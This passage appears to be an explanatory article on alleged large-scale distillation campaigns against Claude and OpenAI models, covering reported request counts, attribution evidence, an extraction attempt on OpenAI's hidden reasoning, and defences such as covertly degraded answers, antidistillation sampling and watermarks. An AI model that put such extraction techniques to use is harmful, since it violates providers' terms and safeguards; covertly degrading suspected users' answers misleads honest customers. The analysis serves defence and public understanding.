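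Anthropic later accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures, which Anthropic raised again in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) report Anthropic's new claims about Alibaba and DeepSeek.

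| Accused by Anthropic | Alleged exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported in February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reported in February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported in February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping weeks, so they can't simply be added together.

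If the average answer in the largest campaign was a thousand tokens long, Claude would have produced about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens for it. This is slightly more than the minimum calculated in the previous section for a model with 10¹¹ incompressible weights. But no known method could recover the weights from those answers, and the accusations concern abilities such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

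Anthropic described several ways of using its model as a teacher. DeepSeek allegedly collected Claude's answers and also had it grade responses against a set of criteria. Those grades can serve as a reward when training a student model. In the September report, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, the student models were trained on the kind of question their users ask, where agreement with Claude matters most commercially.

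On 30 September OpenAI, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, described an attempt to extract its models' *protected reasoning*, the internal record of how they work through a task, which users don't normally see. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

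Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

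### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence consists of account records that only the providers hold. Anthropic explained its attributions in a February post. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans. It also said other companies had seen some of the same actors. These are reasonable grounds for an attribution, but the post doesn't include the records, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

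OpenAI disclosed less. Its post cites no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and the company declined to add any for security reasons, according to CyberScoop. It also gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers had found a related weakness in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect hidden reasoning, and could no longer exploit it after the companies responded. Their finding shows that extraction was possible, but not who attempted it in July or how much they obtained.

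The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake in its dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists of models. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, those lists name models and skills but don't include the number of requests that went to each.

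China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. The ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said then that it was still too soon to judge if Moonshot had used his company's models as teachers.

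The request counts, even if accurate, measure how much data the accused firms collected, not how much the data helped them. Measuring the benefit would require training the same student with and without the collected answers, or at least testing how often the finished model agrees with the alleged teacher, including on the teacher's mistakes. Anthropic's February post reports no such comparison. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions unnamed experts who doubt that distillation alone explains how quickly the Chinese models have improved.

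### Defences and their costs

Providers can look for distillation in their traffic and block the accounts involved, but this requires monitoring customers closely. According to Xataka, Anthropic introduced a detection mechanism in March without announcing it, then withdrew it after a researcher discovered it and critics objected.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

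Other defences change everyone's answers. Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling, from 2025, makes a language model favour tokens that would worsen a student's performance on a task. If the model would normally choose equally between two phrasings and the defence shifts the odds to 70:30, the distribution over phrasings changes by a total variation distance of 0.2 for every user. This may be harmless when both phrasings are equally good, but Diao and colleagues object that any such bias can reduce the quality of the answers honest users receive.

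Diao and colleagues' own method changes the random numbers the model uses to choose its tokens, but not the probabilities. A service normally draws new random numbers for each request. This method instead calculates them from the meaning of the question and the number of similar questions the account has already asked. One account's answers are as varied as before, but different accounts that ask similar questions share random numbers, so the answers they receive overlap.

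In the simplest version, where every request is for the same kind of output, 50 accounts that each make 1,000 requests receive only 1,000 independent answers in total, instead of 50,000. The student's *generalisation gap* is the difference between its average error on the answers it trained on and on new ones. The theoretical bound on this gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent answers, so it is about seven times larger (√50) with the defence than without it.

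Diao and colleagues report that the defence lowered their student models' accuracy in mathematics and programming. It is designed so that a user with one account loses nothing, but that guarantee doesn't extend to an honest organisation that pools answers from many accounts. The defence's benefit also depends on how varied the distiller's questions are, because only similar questions share random numbers.

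A *watermark*, a statistical pattern hidden in a model's choice of words, can help to prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. Sander and colleagues (2024), cited by Diao and colleagues, found that a student trained on watermarked text retains a detectable trace of the pattern, even if only a small part of its training data carried it. If a provider shared its detection method, outsiders could test a suspected copy without seeing the provider's account records.
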